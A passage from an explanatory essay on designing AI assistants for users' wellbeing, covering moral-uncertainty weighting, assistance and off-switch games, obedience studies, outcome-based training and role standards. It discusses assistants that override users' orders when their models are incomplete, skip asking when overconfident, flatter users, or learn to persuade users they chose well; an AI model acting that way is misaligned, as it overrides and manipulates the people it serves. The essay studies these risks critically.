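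Of the three attempts to fix this that the encyclopedia describes, one looks for something that both theories value. A hedonist and a list theorist who counts enjoyment as a good might agree on what a unit of pleasure is worth, but this doesn't obviously help with desire theory. Another attempt assumes that all theories use a single scale, which critics doubt.

The third rescales the theories to give them equal influence, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on all of them. In Maya's case the gap is 6 points on desire theory and 3 on the others, so we would halve the desire scores. The trial would then be best when p is between a third and two thirds, and with p at 0.25 she should stay. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change this advice. Suppose Maya could also take the job and work every weekend, which scores 5 on desire theory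 and 1 on the others. All three gaps would then be 6 points, so we would not halve the desire scores, and the trial would be best at the same p.

A later version equalises how widely scores vary across all possible options, not just the ones on offer. But there are infinitely many possible options, and no obvious way to decide how much each should count. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this method and others that avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously. MacAskill himself cautions that several ways of comparing theories can be reasonable, so practical conclusions don't follow directly. If Scanlon is right that no theory could settle how the goods on a list compare, a list theorist may have no scores to offer.

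An assistant could still use the method to check how well a piece of advice holds up. With p at 0.4, the trial stays best as long as a point of desire satisfaction is worth between about 0.4 and 1.5 points on the other scales. Maya could learn from this that the trial is a fairly safe choice and which views would count against it.

However, someone has to supply the probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues wrote for people weighing their own doubts, and Maya may not have any. If she is convinced that a good life means getting what she wants, an assistant that gives other theories 60% of the weight is overriding her view rather than managing her uncertainty.

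### Giving the assistant a reason to ask

Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley have worked on assistants for which asking the user is the best strategy. In what they call an assistance game, a user and an assistant act in the same world and share a score that depends on what the user actually values, which only the user knows. The assistant therefore can't gain by fooling the user, as it can by fooling its raters in preference training.

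*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose Maya's assistant could put down a deposit tonight on a flat in the new city. It estimates a 70% chance that this would leave her better off by 10, and a 30% chance that it would leave her worse off by 20 because staying is better for her.

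- **Pay now:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Ask first:** 0.7 × 10 = 7

Asking is worth 6 more than paying now, because Maya would say no in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always answers correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

The game assumes that asking questions has no downside. If interrupting Maya does have one, the assistant should ask only when it is smaller than the gain from asking, which is 6 here. If the assistant were 99% sure that the flat was right for her, asking would add only 0.2, and it should probably go ahead with the booking.

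Maya could also answer wrongly. If she did so one time in five, asking would be worth 4.4 instead of 7, and if she did so more than about 46% of the time, the assistant would do better to pay without asking. For a machine whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the advantage of asking:

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. The sensitivity s is how much the person's chance of approving rises, on average, as the action gets better for them. The chance that they overrule the machine's best guess is c. Asking is therefore most valuable when the machine's estimate is uncertain and the person is a good judge.

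The paper's example of the opposite case is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. This is sensible for toddlers, but an assistant that is sure of its own view and has a low opinion of Maya's judgement also has no reason to consult her. The design therefore depends on the assistant having some doubt about its own view, though an assistant with too much doubt does little for her.

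The assistant can also be wrong about which things might matter to her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a machine that infers a person's values from their orders and disobeys when it calculates that an order is a mistake. If the person sometimes errs at random and the machine's model includes everything they care about, it serves them better than a machine that always obeys. If the model omits something they care about, the machine disobeys too often and can serve them worse than an obedient one.

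For example, suppose the assistant's model of Maya includes only pay and travel time. She accepts a Tuesday shift but turns down a Saturday one that pays more and is closer to home, because she is seeing her father that day. No sensible weighting of pay and travel time explains her choices, so the assistant treats the refusal as a mistake and starts trying to correct her.

In the simulations, considering too many things did much less harm than considering too few. It made the machine more obedient than it needed to be, but the machine still did better than one that simply obeyed. That is a reason to include several theories of wellbeing in this design.

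Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a machine to detect that its model was probably missing something. The machine obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often its model would have led it to do the same. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the machine kept obeying. A check like this could reveal that Maya's assistant had overlooked her father, because he affects what she asks for. But it couldn't reveal a good she doesn't care about, such as knowledge, which some objective lists include, because that would never affect her orders.

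In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried an assistance game with real people, who built houses out of blocks in a version of Minecraft. Only the person could see the plan of the house, so the assistant had to work out from their moves which of more than 10^400 possible houses they were building.

An assistant trained with a standard method built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by training the assistant to predict both the plan and the person's next moves, then having it search ahead before acting.

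| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human expert | 1.7 |
| Trained with an assistance game | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

People also needed fewer moves than when they built alone. They were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections, for example by removing several misplaced blocks after they removed one or two. The margins of error on the ratings were 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the advantage over imitation is clear.

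But these people had a plan, and Maya doesn't. In the game, the user already knows the goal and it stays fixed, whereas what Maya wants may change during the year, partly because of the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a written task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The judge could check a programming task by running hidden tests on the code, but before it could judge a year of Maya's life, somebody would have to write down what counts as success.

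### Training on how things turn out

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer at least one widely available mode that aims for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would have to switch it on. Developers would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result immediately.

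Days or weeks later, developers would ask consenting users about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals. They would use the answers first to evaluate the mode and then, if the measures proved sound, to train it.

Users would also choose what role the assistant plays. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Maya might want a concierge to book the removal van, a collaborator for her budget and a coach for the decision itself. The coach would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, and she could overrule it or change its role. The coach would also point out patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance.

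The main technical difficulty is working out which replies contributed to a result that appears much later. In one of the paper's examples, someone keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably busy. Each reply is reasonable, but weeks of them can stop the user from facing the truth.

If Maya reports some regret after 400 replies, her answer doesn't show which replies contributed to it. Suppose a change to the assistant's replies lowers regret by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, while everything else in people's lives makes their answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer would need about 6,300 people using each version to detect the difference reliably, by the usual rule for sample sizes.

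Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a usable signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing.** For example, does it help the user see another person's side, or tolerate not knowing? Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
- **Train a model to predict the outcome partway through.** If the predicted outcome goes from 5 to 4 after one reply and to 7 after the next, the replies earn −1 and +3. These add up to the overall change of 2, so the assistant gets more frequent feedback without a new goal to chase.
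- **Compare whole conversations by how they turned out.** This avoids dividing up the credit, but the developer has to wait for the results.

They also answer four objections, with varying success.

| Objection | Their reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most people like the current style, and an assistant that lectures would put them off | Keep the current style and make the new mode optional | People who most need a challenge may not choose one |
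| Later outcomes are noisy, and collecting them threatens privacy | Collect little, and only with consent. Engagement measures also shape people's lives, and nobody audits them | People who answer a follow-up may differ from those who don't |
| The mode would impose contested values | Users choose the mode, see its reasons and can overrule it | Defaults and labels can still steer people, as the paper admits |
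| A better interface would be enough | A model trained for approval would keep working against the interface | How much it would do so is an empirical question |

The first problem is a real one, since most of the people who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three styles preferred the sycophantic one.

Anderson and colleagues say their proposal doesn't require any single philosophical doctrine, but choosing which outcomes to measure partly commits them to one. Measuring progress towards goals fits desire theory, while a hedonist would rather track moods. Regret is a problematic measure on any theory, because Maya may end up glad of whichever choice she makes. An assistant trained to reduce her regret could also learn to persuade her that she had chosen well. This is the same problem that thumbs-up ratings have, but it would arise months later and with more at stake.

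The paper proposes the mode but doesn't test it. It argues that the present approach falls short, citing the UK trial in which people readily followed personal advice but had no lasting gains in wellbeing. That trial is a good reason to measure later outcomes, but it doesn't show that training an assistant on them would help.

### Holding the assistant to the standards of its role

People who disagree about wellbeing can still agree that an assistant should tell Maya about the rent and shouldn't flatter her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* builds on this kind of agreement. It accepts that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade price against quality. For a general assistant, it proposes aiming at the ideal of a good assistant, and suggests what that might involve:

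- The assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, or that what they want in one part of life carries over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard and may have no better option. It helps the user make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
- It respects the user's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
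- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

Maya's assistant would still need to learn about her, but it would use what it learned to help her well, not to maximise an estimate of her wellbeing.

The paper argues that preference training already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful rather than report what they want for their own lives, so their ratings teach the model a standard of conduct. On this reading, the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use are rough versions of this design, so it is by far the most widely tried of the four.

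Assistants of this kind gave mostly safe advice in the UK trial, but they flattered people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the flattery may come from developers applying the standard badly, as when OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. Training assistants to meet a written standard may reduce it, as Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests.

Developers often set an assistant's standards by pooling many people's ratings, which the paper compares to a voting rule. A majority that doesn't notice a kind of harm can outvote the few who suffer it. The paper instead recommends that the people affected negotiate the standards, and that different kinds of assistant have different standards. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single one.

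Working out what everyone affected would agree to takes a lot of time and information, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use approximations that need less of both and suit the situation. It assumes that agreement aims at mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, though it mentions alternatives. On that assumption, disagreement about what welfare is leads to disagreement about what people should agree to.

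Applying the standards raises the same dispute. A good assistant gives Maya the information she needs, but hundreds of facts bear on her decision, and it has to choose which to put first. It can stay neutral about whether she should move, but if she asks it to plan her year, it has to suggest how she spends her Saturdays. Unless someone checks how users are doing later, an assistant could also meet every standard while its users' lives got worse.

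### Using the designs together

A developer can combine more than one design. Standards of conduct could rule out flattery and hidden steering whichever theory of wellbeing is right. Within those limits, the assistant could use several theories to find questions worth asking Maya, such as how her Saturdays feel and whether she would still want the job after a week with the team. It could ask these questions only when her answer might change the plan and a mistake would be serious, and otherwise get on with the work.

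Training on later outcomes is the hardest part to fit in. An assistant rewarded for low regret has an incentive to manage what Maya thinks of her decision, even if its standards forbid manipulation. The developer could avoid creating this incentive by using follow-ups only to audit the assistant. If people who used the coach saw less of their families, staff could look for the cause and revise the standards.

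This would be slower than training on the outcomes directly, and it wouldn't remove the pressure completely. A company that kept whichever version produced the least regret would still, over many versions, select for assistants that are good at making people feel they chose well. So it would also need to check things that an assistant can't improve just by talking to Maya, such as whether the rent in the new city used up her raise.
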